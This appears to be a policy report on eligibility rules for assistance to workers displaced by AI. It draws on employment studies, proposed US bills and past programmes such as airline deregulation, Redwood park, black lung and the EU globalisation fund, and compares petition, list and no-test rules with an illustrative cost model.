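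Mehdi also warned against reading too much into the fall in programming jobs. The hiring rate in coding-heavy occupations dropped from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. Iscenko and Millet (2026) make a related objection to the American study. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They argue that employment fell later because firms had already stopped replacing people who left.

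Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some differences appeared before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Their best reply is that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. High interest rates alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

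Education is a more serious problem for attribution. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points compared with the least exposed fifth. Allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs halved the difference to 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, an estimate too imprecise to rule out chance. Graduates' jobs may have been shrinking for some other reason, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect.

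AI is probably responsible for some of the fall in entry-level hiring in the United States and France, though the share is very uncertain. The Canadian results are a good reason to doubt that AI explains most of the trouble young people are having everywhere. But those results come from a household survey, which can miss changes in small groups, and they cover everyone from 15 to 29, including many students with part-time jobs. None of the three studies has data from after August 2026, so any effects of more recent AI systems would not appear in them.

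Researchers with millions of payroll records cannot yet tell whether the American gap attributable to AI is closer to 18 points or to zero. An official with 40 days to review one firm's records would have more detail about that firm but no comparison group.

### What exposure measures can and cannot show

All three studies depend on a measure of AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly used scores based on OpenAI's GPT-4 rating to what extent language models could do each occupation's tasks. They checked the results against Anthropic's data on the tasks people use its Claude models for. The French researchers also had a language model rate tasks, and considered whether a job requires physical presence or dealing with people. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators ranked among the most exposed.

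Researchers can combine these scores with employment records to see which groups may be at risk. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes studies of which places and groups are most exposed and which could best adapt. A government could use such studies to decide where to send advisers or which industries to survey.

But exposure is a poor guide even to what happens to a whole occupation. About 30 percent of the occupations in the most exposed fifth employed more young people in June 2026 than in November 2022, while about 40 percent of those in the least exposed fifth employed the same number or fewer. Some of this is because AI can have opposite effects on occupations with the same exposure score. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes how AI can replace people but can also make them more productive and so increase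 demand for their work.

Workers in the same occupation can also fare differently despite having the same exposure score. A chart from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, shows that employment among young customer service representatives fell after ChatGPT's release, while employment among older ones held fairly steady or grew.

The score is even less useful for judging a single layoff. Suppose 1,000 customer service representatives in a region would lose their jobs in a normal year, and AI raises the number to 1,200. All 1,200 have the same score, so it can't show which 200 layoffs were caused by AI. An official relying on the score would have to either certify everyone and be wrong about the cause in five cases out of six, or refuse everyone and leave the 200 people displaced by AI without help.

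That may be acceptable for the sake of a simple rule, but such a rule would not establish that AI caused anyone's layoff.

### Can employers be believed?

Employers hold much of the evidence, so the easiest approach is to ask them. In March 2025 New York added a question to the form that employers use to give notice of large layoffs. It asks whether automation or other new technology was a reason for the layoffs, and employers who tick the box are asked to specify the technology, such as AI. By early 2026 no employer had ticked it.

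Employers were much more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025, employers cited AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts, roughly 4.5 percent.

These figures measure different things, because Challenger counts announcements nationwide, including cuts that may happen later or not at all. Still, the contrast is unsurprising given employers' incentives. A company announcing layoffs may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient rather than that it is losing customers. The French Treasury says that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons. An employer gains nothing by ticking the box on a government form, and risks bad publicity.

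An employer's account of AI's role in job cuts can change within months, as Amazon's did. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, Jassy said they were about the company's culture and were not really driven by AI, at least for the moment. Both statements could be true, but an official who had read only the first would probably have reached a different decision from one who had read only the second.

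New York's empty boxes are weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs there, and Challenger's 55,000 is also weak evidence of the national total. The true total could be lower if firms are using AI as an excuse, or higher if many prefer not to mention it.

If benefits depended on whether an employer attributed a layoff to AI, the employer's incentives would change. If the government paid, as it did under TAA, a manager could help departing staff by blaming AI, at no cost to the firm. If the firm had to pay, it would look for another explanation. Investigators would need other evidence to check the employer's answer, as the BMC Software case showed. If a firm tells shareholders that AI has cut its support costs by a fifth, then tells the Department of Labor that AI had nothing to do with its layoffs, it should at least have to explain the difference.

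### Bills that would make employers disclose more

Two Senate bills would require employers to give more information. One, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add a statement to the federal WARN notice whenever AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. The employer would have to describe the AI and how the firm used it, estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to it, and list anything done to retrain the workers.

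A "good-faith" estimate would be enough. The company with 250 lost jobs could report 36, 38 or 40 percent in good faith, depending on how it treated the ten overlapping jobs. The Department of Labor would have 300 days after the bill became law to publish guidance on making the estimate, and could use that guidance to choose one method. Employers would have to comply a year after the bill became law.

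The bigger weakness is that it would miss some large layoffs. Federal law generally requires notice of a mass layoff at one site only if it affects at least 500 people, or at least 50 who make up a third of the site's workforce. If the 1,000 support staff all worked at one site, cutting 250 of them would meet neither threshold, so the company would not have to disclose anything. New York requires notice for 250 people, or for 25 if they make up a third of the site's workforce, so the same layoff would only just require notice there.

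The WARN Act also defines a mass layoff separately from a plant closing, and the bill's new requirement mentions only mass layoffs. A company that replaced an entire call centre with AI and shut the building could argue that it didn't have to disclose the replacement.

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the other bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter, not only after a large layoff, on the people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also have to report positions they had decided not to fill because of it. This bill is the more useful of the two for young workers, since it would at least count some of the jobs that nobody was offered. But it would still rely on each company's own judgment of what AI had caused.

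Both bills were still only proposals in early 2026, and both will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

The PREPARE Act would also add questions about AI to several federal surveys and set up a programme through which companies could volunteer data on how they use it. The government could use the volunteered data only for statistics, not for enforcement. That restriction makes sense because few companies would volunteer information that officials could use against them, but it also means that an investigator deciding a group's claim couldn't look at the data.

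A better form would ask for facts instead of a percentage. The support company could report how many calls it received before and after the change, how many its software handled without a person, how many customers called back, how many jobs it moved abroad and how many vacancies it left unfilled. An official could then calculate AI's share of the job losses in the same way for every firm and check several of the answers against the software supplier's logs. This method would work much less well for the marketing department, where nobody counts the work.

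## What happened when other programmes changed the burden of proof?

Airline workers had to prove that deregulation had cost them their jobs, and 15 years later none had succeeded. Timber workers in California did not have to prove what had caused their layoffs, and the government paid 3,500 of them, including many whose layoffs were unrelated to the event it was compensating them for. The federal programme for coal miners with black lung disease has moved between strict and loose standards of proof. The European Union has dropped its causal test and now requires only a minimum number of redundancies.

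### Airline deregulation

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled which routes US airlines flew and what they charged. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out most of those controls. Many employees had taken their jobs because regulation made the industry secure, so Congress added an Employee Protection Program, promising monthly cash payments and a first claim on vacancies at other airlines.

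To get the cash, an employee needed four years' service with a regulated airline when the act took effect. The airline then had to go bankrupt or have a "major contraction", which the Department of Transportation (2010) defined as losing at least 7.5 percent of its full-time staff in 12 months. Deregulation also had to be "the major cause". According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Air Line Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Mikva, 1993), officials took this to mean a substantial cause that was more important than any other and accounted for at least 40 percent of the damage. That was a little looser than TAA's original test, under which a cause had to outweigh all the others combined.

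Applications began to arrive in January 1979. The Board had decided none of them when it closed at the end of 1984, and the Department of Transportation inherited them. Employees of 13 airlines had applied by then. The Department chose five airlines as test cases and put the other applications on hold. Its administrative law judges took until February 1990 to finish hearing the five cases. They found for the workers at Braniff and, in one of two rounds of cuts, at United. In September 1991 the Department overruled the judges and rejected all five cases.

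Braniff had been a healthy airline with little competition on many of its routes. Fearing that larger rivals would take its passengers, it expanded enormously once the act allowed it to, and by 1979 it was the country's sixth-largest trunk carrier. Then fuel prices and interest rates rose, a recession began, and in May 1982 the airline stopped flying.

The Department reasoned that deregulation had allowed Braniff to expand but had not forced it to, so the expansion was Braniff's own doing. But when rivals used the same freedom to enter Braniff's markets, the Department counted their competition as an effect of deregulation. Mikva pointed out that the same expansion could therefore be attributed either to deregulation or to the airline's own choice, depending on which airline's employees had applied. The court sent the case back in September 1993. Even if the Department now decided that the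 act had caused Braniff's expansion, it would still have to decide whether the expansion had failed because of the act, and whether that failure was the major cause of the bankruptcy.

An AI programme would face the same problem, because a company chooses whether to replace its support staff with software. Officials could decide that AI caused the layoffs, or that it only made the managers' decision possible.

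Even a favourable finding would not have brought the workers any money at the time. The act made payments depend on Congress appropriating funds, and in 1987 Justice Blackmun wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that Congress had never done so and the cash programme had never operated. No group had qualified by the 1993 ruling. Congress repealed the whole programme in 1998, according to the Department of Labor's *Airline Employee Protection Program; Rescission of Regulations* (2006).

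So the airline case is poor evidence that a strict test alone keeps people from being paid, because the lack of funding would have prevented payment under any test. It is better evidence about speed, since officials took more than 12 years to decide five cases. A court also found fault with the reasoning in the one case it examined.

The right to be hired, by contrast, didn't require employees to show why the airline had let them go. Those with four years' service qualified if they lost their jobs within ten years of deregulation, unless they had been fired for misconduct or left voluntarily. In the district court opinion in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock*, Gesell (1986) explains that the Senate's bill had required proof of cause for both benefits, but a conference committee removed the requirement from the hiring right. He added that Congress had apparently been "more generous with the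 airlines' money than with the public's". The president of United Airlines had told Congress that there was no way to separate victims of deregulation from victims of ordinary business conditions.

Many airlines refused to recognise a duty to hire, and 15 of them challenged the Labor Department's rules. A separate dispute over whether Congress could veto those rules went to the Supreme Court. In Murphy (1995), an appeals court was still hearing the case of 40 pilots whom Braniff had furloughed in 1982 and Northwest Airlines had not hired. Dropping the causal test had removed one subject of dispute, but the airlines, which had to provide the jobs, contested other parts of the programme.

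### Redwood National Park

In March 1978 Congress added 48,000 acres of timberland to Redwood National Park in northern California. The same law created a generous programme for timber workers, which helped win over opponents of the expansion. President Carter signed it but objected that the government should give equal treatment to all workers who lost jobs through no fault of their own (DeForest 1999, *Watershed Restoration, Jobs-in-the-Woods, and Community Assistance*).

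Under Congress' *Public Law 95-250* (1978), officials first decided whether an employer was affected, mostly by checking percentages:

- A logging firm had to own at least 3 percent of the acreage authorised for the expansion.
- A sawmill had to get at least 15 percent of its wood from such firms, or belong entirely to one of them.
- A contractor needed at least 15 percent of its employees' hours to be connected with the land.

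The law then "conclusively presumed" that the park had caused any layoff of a covered worker at those employers between 31 May 1977 and 30 September 1980, so nobody could defeat a claim by proving another cause, such as snow on the logging road. Workers still needed a minimum record of service, and those who had lost their jobs for reasons that would bar them from unemployment insurance did not qualify.

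Benefits matched the worker's full former pay and in most cases ended by September 1984. Workers who would be 60 by then could draw them until 65. Those with at least five years' service could instead take a lump sum, typically $32,000 to $45,000.

By December 1988 the programme had spent about $104 million on 3,500 people, GAO reported in 1993, although Congress had authorised $25 million. GAO had warned in 1980 that 88 percent more workers than expected had qualified in the first 18 months. *Unemployment Compensation, Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance* (Ahart, 1980), a GAO director's testimony from February that year, put the number who had qualified at 1,735, which implies a forecast of about 920.

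If the $25 million was meant for those 920 workers, it allowed about $27,000 for each. The programme spent about $30,000 a person, so nearly all of the overrun came from paying more people than planned.

The presumption was one reason for the high numbers. GAO's *Congress Should Scale Down Redwood Employee Program Benefits* (1980) estimated that at least 30 percent of the workers who had qualified did so during temporary interruptions to their work, such as maintenance shutdowns, bad weather and road closures. Some workers qualified after quitting voluntarily or during a lockout.

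But if the same share applied to all 3,500 recipients, excluding those people would still have left about 2,450, far more than the forecast. Part of the remainder came from how officials applied the law. Ahart said the Department of Labor had certified entire corporate divisions when only part of their logging was in the expansion area. The forecast may also have been too low, though the highest of several that DeForest lists from 1977 and 1978 was only about 1,300 direct jobs.

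The benefits also attracted people. At one employer, 46 of the 47 workers aged 55 or over had asked to be laid off, and officials thought senior workers were using their seniority to get benefits rather than to keep their jobs. Most of the seven employers GAO contacted gave similar accounts. Union representatives generally denied that the benefits had made people less willing to work, but a 60-year-old logger offered full pay until retirement would seem to have little reason to turn it down.

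The programme also left out people whom the park had clearly hurt. Only timber businesses could count as affected employers, so a café that lost its customers when the loggers left could not get its staff covered. Officials told GAO that some businesses outside the timber industry had declined dramatically because of the park but could not be certified.

The presumption settled the question of cause at once, but payments still required a lot of paperwork. State officials needed employment records going back to 1973 to calculate each worker's weekly benefit. Health cover for most workers began 18 months late. The retraining rules took 14 months to appear, and by then officials had lost contact with many workers. Only 432 of the 3,500 workers enrolled in retraining.

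### Black lung

Miners get black lung disease from breathing coal dust. Since 1969 federal law has provided benefits for miners who are totally disabled by the disease and for the families of those who die from it. Smoking and other illnesses can cause similar breathing problems, so a doctor may be unable to tell how much of a miner's disability came from the mine. Congress therefore created presumptions that let miners rely partly on their work history, and it loosened and tightened them several times.

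A law that took effect in 1978 was especially generous. For claims filed over the next two years, officials generally had to presume that miners were totally disabled if they had ten years of mining work and one supporting medical finding, such as an X-ray or breathing test. Officials also had to review many claims they had denied before.

The effect was very large. According to GAO's *Black Lung Program* (1990), the Department of Labor handled about 90 percent of all the claims it approved through 1988 under the rules of that two-year period. The approval rate for other claims between 1973 and 1988 was below 10 percent, even after appeals.

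The presumptions were not the only cause of that contrast. The two-year group included older claims that had built up, and GAO said that less dust in the mines and healthier miners had helped lower approval rates. But miners' lungs can't have changed enough in two years to explain such a sharp rise and fall.

Officials approved many black lung claims on weak evidence. The Social Security Administration handled the earliest claims and some of the later reviews. GAO's *Legislation Allows Black Lung Benefits To Be Awarded Without Adequate Evidence* (1980) sampled the agency's approvals and found that in 88.5 percent of cases the medical evidence was inadequate to establish disability or death from the disease. Officials had accepted inconclusive tests, years of mining and spouses' sworn statements as evidence, all of which the law allowed. GAO's *Legislation Authorized Benefits Without Adequate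 Evidence of Black Lung or Disability* found the same problem in most of the Labor Department's approvals.

GAO measured how much evidence there was, not how many decisions were wrong. In many of the 88.5 percent of cases, the disease may have been real but impossible to prove, especially for widows whose husbands had died before anyone took a good X-ray.

The Department had already introduced stricter medical criteria when Congress tightened the law in December 1981, but disputes continued. GAO's *Adjudication of Black Lung Claims by Labor's Office of Administrative Law Judges* (1985) counted 20,450 cases awaiting a decision by the judges in September 1984. The judges had disposed of about 4,800 in roughly the previous eleven months, so clearing the backlog at that rate would take nearly four years.

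In 2010 Congress restored a presumption that black lung caused a miner's disability if the miner has a totally disabling lung impairment and worked at least 15 years underground, or on the surface in similar conditions. The company that would have to pay can rebut this by showing that the miner doesn't have black lung or that the disease played no part in the disability. The figures below, from GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program*, cover miners' claims from January 2013 to August 2024.

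| Stage | Claims decided | Median time since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Labor's proposed decision | 52,256 | 0.7 years |
| Administrative law judge | 3,876 | 3.4 years |
| Benefits Review Board | 1,276 | 4.9 years |
| Federal court of appeals | 59 | 6.7 years |

Most claims never reached a judge's decision. But a Labor Department official told GAO that the companies liable for benefits generally appeal when a miner wins, so the delays fall heavily on people with good cases. Faster decisions at each stage would only partly reduce these delays. GAO found that every stage took less than a year on average in 2008, but appeals prolonged the process, and higher bodies sent some claims back to be decided again.

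The difference from the redwood programme is partly legal. Nobody could rebut the redwood presumption, so there was nothing to argue about once officials had certified the employer. A coal company can use its own doctors and lawyers to rebut the black lung presumption. This lets it try to stop benefits going to someone whose illness has another cause, but it also brings back much of the dispute the presumption was supposed to avoid.

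### The European fund

The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund has paid for help after large redundancies since 2007. Governments, not workers, apply to the fund, and they have to pay part of the cost. Most of the money goes to retraining, career advice and help with starting a business. Allowances can make up no more than 35 percent of a package, so the fund offers much less cash than TAA did.

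To get money from the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, a government at first had to show that major changes in world trade had led to at least 1,000 redundancies. In 2009 the EU lowered the threshold to 500 and temporarily accepted the financial crisis as a cause. Since 2021 the main requirement has been 200 redundancies, usually within four months at one company and its suppliers. Any cause is accepted, and the regulation gives digitalisation and automation as examples. If a European company cut 250 jobs because of falling demand, AI and a move abroad, its government could apply without working out how many jobs each cause accounted for.

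The European Commission reported that the fund had offered help to almost 160,000 workers in 166 cases by about 2021. It had made about €652 million available, or roughly €4,100 a worker. TAA certified nearly as many people in a single year in the mid-2000s.

In a 2013 report, the European Court of Auditors found that nearly all eligible workers in the cases it examined had access to personalised help. But a third of the money reimbursed income support that national governments would have paid anyway, and approving an application took 41 weeks on average. The Commission, the European Parliament and national governments were all involved in approvals. A causal test accounts for only some of that delay, and removing it left the other steps in place.

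Dropping the test did not lead to a large number of claims either. Governments probably had little reason to apply when they had to share the cost and could use other European money for retraining. In 2024 the EU cut the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices, and moved the money to other priorities. The fund remains open in 2026, and its current rules run until the end of 2027. In 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to people who were about to lose their jobs.

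### What each rule got wrong

| Programme | Burden of proof | Main error | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cash | Deregulation was the major cause | Exclusion: no group had qualified by 1993 | Over 12 years to reject five test cases | No benefits paid by 1993 |
| Airline hiring right | Four years' service and an involuntary job loss | Inclusion, by design | Rules still in court after nine years | Fell on other airlines |
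| Redwood | Employer's link to the park land, with no proof of what caused the layoff | Inclusion: at least 30 percent early on, with some exclusion | 1,735 workers eligible in 18 months | About $30,000 a person |
| Black lung, 1978–80 claims | Years of mining and limited medical evidence | Probably inclusion | Four-year backlog before judges in 1984 | Continuing monthly benefits |
| Black lung, after 1981 | Fuller medical proof | Probably exclusion | Under a year a stage in 2008, plus appeals | The same benefits for fewer people |
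| European fund, since 2021 | At least 200 redundancies, whatever the cause | Exclusion of people who lose jobs in small layoffs | 41 weeks on average in earlier cases | About €4,100 a worker up to 2021 |

Looser standards of proof let in more people who arguably should not have qualified, but the cost of these mistakes depended on what each person received. If 30 of every 100 redwood recipients qualified for unrelated reasons and received $30,000 each, the mistakes cost $900,000. At the European fund's average of about €4,000 per person, 30 similar mistakes would have cost about €120,000. That money would have paid for courses and advice, which few people would give up a job to get.

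Ahart proposed something similar for the American programmes in 1980. Workers would first use up their ordinary unemployment insurance and could then draw about the same rate for up to 52 more weeks. The highest state maximum at the time was $202 a week, so nobody would have received more than about $10,500 on top of their insurance. Even with the same presumption and the same 3,500 people, the redwood programme's cash benefits would have cost at most $37 million, and many of the older loggers would probably have kept working.

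## Which eligibility rules would keep disputes over evidence small?

Disputes over evidence stay smaller when eligibility depends on something easy to check, such as a job title or a layoff date, than when officials have to decide why an employer cut a job. For AI, the most promising approach is probably better support for everyone who loses a job, with extra help for people whose occupations are on a published list. Some of the extra help would go to people AI had not displaced, and the best rule depends largely on how much that matters.

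Proposals so far rely on five kinds of rule:

| Rule | What makes a worker eligible | What people would argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Petition with a causal test | Officials find that AI helped cause the group's layoffs | The cause of each layoff |
| Employer's declaration | The employer says that AI was a reason | Whether the employer is right |
| List | The worker's occupation or industry is on it | What belongs on the list, and who held which job |
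| Labour-market indicators | Employment, hiring or wage figures pass a set level | Which figures to use, and what level |
| No test of cause | The worker lost a job | Whether the worker quit or was fired for misconduct |

### Petitions that name technology

The smallest change would be to add AI to the causes that TAA recognised. In 2018 Senator Gary Peters and three other Democrats proposed the TAA for Automation Act. According to a TAA reform plan from The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, a group of workers could have qualified if their firm had begun using technology for what was previously "human work" and the change had contributed meaningfully to the job losses. As described, the test did not require falling sales, so programmers at a growing software firm could have passed it.

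The sponsors also planned to cover people whose employer had lost business to a more automated rival. The Century Foundation's example is a small trucking company that loses its customers to a national one with self-driving trucks. *Making the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Work for the New Economy* (Curnin, Heintze and Johnson, 2021) also proposes extending TAA to job losses caused by technology and completely redesigning its training.

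Petitions suit large layoffs. At the support company that cut 250 of its 1,000 jobs, one investigation could settle the question for everyone. But if 200 small firms bought the same accounting software and each let one bookkeeper go, officials would need 200 investigations to help 200 people. Under TAA's two-worker rule, a lone bookkeeper could not have filed a petition without help. The Century Foundation expects AI to displace many people this way, a few at a time across a whole occupation.

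### Letting the employer's word decide

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require some employers to estimate how much of a mass layoff was due to AI. The bill does not tie any benefits to that estimate, but it sets aside $1 million to study how a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" might work. The study would consider which data and what threshold of evidence should decide eligibility, and the employer's estimate is an obvious candidate for that data.

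A rule based on employers' own reports would be very quick to apply. If the support company reported that AI had caused 38 percent of its job losses, and the law required at least 10 percent, all 250 people could qualify the same day. But employers' accounts of AI's role are unreliable.

An employer's statement about the cause of a layoff could count only in the worker's favour. The Century Foundation suggested a similar rule for work moved abroad. Employers would have to say in their layoff notice if they were cutting jobs because the work was moving abroad, and an individual could use the notice as proof. If there was no notice, workers could report the move themselves, and state officials could check news reports, company websites and messages to employees. The same approach would work for AI. To discourage exaggeration, officials could audit a sample of statements and fine firms that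 lied.

The PREPARE Act's study would also examine whether petitions should come from individuals or groups, whether workers should get preliminary approval while officials investigate, and whether the Department of Labor could use AI to help decide cases. Preliminary approval is promising for services such as career advice, because workers would have nothing to repay if they were later refused. But the study would take up to two years, so if the next Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the results would not be due until mid-2029.

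### Lists of occupations and industries

With a list, officials investigate an occupation instead of a layoff, so one decision could cover all 200 bookkeepers.

In an earlier plan, *Mounting a Response to Technological Unemployment*, The Century Foundation proposed that an independent commission score every occupation on how easily technology could do its tasks, using O\*NET, a federal database of what each job involves. Occupations above a minimum score would be "pre-certified". A state, union or group of workers could then petition for one of those occupations by showing that it had shrunk in the state, for example by 8 percent over three years, and that new technology was involved. A successful petition would cover everyone in that occupation across the state.

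The think tank's later plan removed the need for a state petition. Each year, a national board would publish a list of occupations that were losing an above-average number of jobs, if it could attribute a significant part of the loss to automation. Anyone laid off from a listed occupation could apply individually, and a local office would decide the claim.

Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official who wrote Equitable Growth's history of TAA, recommends presumptive eligibility for similar reasons. Workers in high-risk occupations or industries would qualify automatically when they lost their jobs, with little paperwork. Speed is one of his three principles, and he would limit how many days after a layoff any help could take to be approved. He would also offer some services before the layoff to people who expected it and wanted to change careers.

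If a list determines eligibility, the argument about cause shifts to the people who write the list. Their choice of method can greatly change the result, as the Century Foundation's review of the research shows. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations that technology could replace, while a later OECD study, using more detail about people's tasks, put just under 9 percent of jobs at high risk.

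Scores can also be a poor guide to where jobs disappear. The Century Foundation compared average employment in 2013–15 with 2016–18 and set the changes beside the consultancy McKinsey's estimates of how much of each occupation existing technology could automate:

| Occupation | Jobs lost | Automation score |
|---|---|---|
| Executive secretaries and assistants | 240,311 | 54% |
| Retail salespersons | 80,363 | 47% |
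| Computer programmers | 51,517 | 38% |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 37,310 | 86% |
| Fast-food cooks | 14,457 | 89% |

A list limited to occupations scoring at least 70 percent would have covered the cooks and left out the secretaries, salespeople and programmers. Technology may not have caused all of those job losses, but a board that ignored them would have struggled to defend its list. This is a good reason to use both scores and actual job losses, as the Century Foundation proposed, and to revise the list every year.

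Officials would also need to know what work each person did. Someone with the title "office manager" may have spent most of the week on bookkeeping. Officials could usually establish this from payroll records, job advertisements and a description of the person's duties, which is much easier than establishing why the firm cut the job.

### Using labour-market figures

Senator Mark Warner's draft *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would not require workers to show that AI or another emerging technology was the "sole or primary cause" of their difficulties. Instead, the Secretary of Labor would use figures such as unemployment claims, wage records, entry-level hiring and occupational employment to decide which groups should have priority.

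Those groups would include:

- people receiving unemployment benefits, and other displaced workers
- people whose hours, earnings or job opportunities had fallen materially
- recent graduates and entry-level workers facing weaker hiring
- workers in occupations, industries or regions that the Secretary identified as exposed to AI or to falling demand
- people trying to move into occupations that were short of workers

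A person in any one of the listed groups would get priority if they also faced job loss or other disruption and needed help finding stable work. The list is so broad that most jobseekers could probably qualify. But priority would not guarantee payment, and the fund could spend only what Congress appropriated. A local office with money for 100 training places and 1,000 people with priority would have to choose among them. The bill's text on priority includes no ranking, so disputes would shift from what caused a person's job loss to who should get a place.

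Read literally, the rule against requiring proof that AI was the primary cause would still allow a requirement to prove that it was *a* cause. The bill's emphasis on labour-market figures suggests that Warner wants to avoid individual proof altogether, but the clause could state this more clearly.

An indicator rule could be almost automatic if the law set the thresholds in advance. Warner's draft doesn't, so the Secretary would have a lot of discretion. But fixed thresholds can delay help. If a state has 10,000 bookkeepers and loses 100 of those jobs every quarter, it would take two years to reach an 8 percent threshold, or 800 lost jobs. The first people to lose their jobs would need help long before then, so the rule would have to cover layoffs that happened before the threshold was reached or use faster measures, such as weekly unemployment claims.

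Better data would help both indicators and lists. Warner's bill would give states grants to add job titles, hours and work locations to their wage records.

### Dropping the test of cause

When TAA closed to new groups of workers in 2022, the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute's *Why U.S. Policymakers Should Renew TAA (For Everyone)* (2022) suggested renewing it without the trade requirement. The institute would consider offering TAA's services to perhaps any worker who lost a job for reasons beyond their control.

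It argued that dropping the test of whether a layoff was trade-related would save some of the money spent on making that decision. The saving is probably small. The Department certified 801 petitions in fiscal year 2021. Even if each had cost $20,000 to investigate, which is a guess and probably too high, the total would have been about $16 million, less than 3 percent of a budget of roughly $600 million. The better reasons to drop the test are that it delays help and that many workers never apply.

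Most benefits in Senator Ron Wyden's October 2026 unemployment bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would not depend on why a person is out of work. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill would extend ordinary unemployment insurance to more kinds of workers and create a "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside it. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, it would also double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped. Blake puts the trigger at an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent.

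The bill's "Transition Wages", by contrast, would go to people displaced by technological change while they learn new skills, so somebody would have to decide whether technology caused their job loss. Blake says the payments could add up to 26 weeks of support, but also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a practical case for relying on unemployment insurance, which already operates in every state, whereas a new programme would first require difficult and contentious decisions about eligibility. That case is persuasive on speed, but existing insurance has large gaps. In *NELP Applauds the Introduction of the Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness*, a National Employment Law Project statement on an earlier Wyden bill, the group's president, Rebecca Dixon, said that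 most jobless workers were not eligible for benefits. The ineligible share would be lower among workers who were laid off, because the jobless also include people who quit or have never had a job. Even so, dropping the test of what caused a job loss would not by itself bring in everyone.

### Three rules for 100,000 laid-off workers

To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose 100,000 people are laid off in a year, 20,000 of them because of AI. In practice, nobody would know the second number. These figures are invented, and the rates below are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

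Half of the 20,000 people displaced by AI belong to a group that files a petition, and officials approve 7,500 of these 10,000 applicants. A tenth of the other 80,000 workers also belong to groups that file, and officials approve 4,000 of these 8,000 applicants. Some of those 4,000 lost their jobs for other reasons at the same site as people displaced by AI, so one certification covers both groups.

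A list of eligible occupations would cover 16,000 of the workers displaced by AI, or four-fifths, and 20,000 of the others, or a quarter.

**No test.** All 100,000 qualify, assuming that everyone meets the other conditions.

| Rule | Displaced by AI and eligible | Displaced by AI but missed | Others eligible | Share of eligible people displaced by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions | 7,500 | 12,500 | 4,000 | 65% |
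| List | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 44% |
| No test | 20,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 20% |

The petition rule misses most of the workers it is meant to help, and making the causal test stricter or looser would not change that much. Officials wrongly refuse 2,500 people, but another 10,000 get no help because nobody files a petition for them, so half of the displaced workers would go without help even if officials decided every petition correctly.

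The assumption that petitions would reach 37.5 percent of displaced workers is close to a rough estimate that TAA certified about 37 workers for every 100 jobs lost to Chinese imports in the mid-2000s. The rates for the list are more speculative because no government has run one for AI.

These figures include everyone who could claim. Fewer people would claim under any of the rules, because some would never hear about the help and others would turn it down.

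### How the cost of a mistake changes the ranking

Each rule makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss someone displaced by AI, or it can pay someone who lost a job for another reason. To compare the rules, suppose that every payment to someone outside the target group wastes $10,000. The total cost of a rule's mistakes is then:

total cost = people missed × cost of missing one + others paid × $10,000

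The cost of missing a displaced worker is harder to put in dollars, since it could include lost earnings, poor health and a family's financial trouble. The table tries three values:

| Cost of missing one worker | Petitions | List | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | **$165 million** | $240 million | $800 million |
| $50,000 | $665 million | **$400 million** | $800 million |
| $200,000 | $2.54 billion | $1 billion | **$800 million** |

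Petitions do best if missing a worker costs less than about $18,800. The list does best between that and $150,000, and having no test does best above that.

Stricter rules make more sense when benefits are more expensive. If each unneeded payment wasted $30,000, roughly what the redwood programme spent per person, the list would be better than petitions only if missing a worker cost more than about $56,500. Dropping the test would make sense only if that cost exceeded $450,000. A government that wants a loose rule should therefore keep the benefit modest.

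The best rule also depends on how many workers AI displaces. If AI had displaced 60,000 of the 100,000 workers and the other rates stayed the same, having no test would become the best rule once missing a worker cost more than $25,000. There is little point in testing for displacement by AI when AI has displaced most of the people looking for work.

The list's advantage depends on how well the board chooses the jobs on it. Suppose the board chose poorly, so that only half of the people displaced by AI held listed jobs, and a quarter of the others did too. The list would then never be the best of the three options. Petitions would do better if missing someone did little harm, and having no test would do better if it did a lot.

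The biggest assumption is that helping a worker displaced for another reason is a waste. Leibenluft disagrees. Another of his principles is commitment, by which he means support that matches the scale of the disruption, and he wants policymakers to err on the side of including too many people. He argues that TAA's designers put so much effort into keeping the wrong workers out that they failed to get the right ones in. If helping the other 80,000 is worth what it costs, paying them isn't a mistake, and the no-test rule is the best choice at any value in the table.

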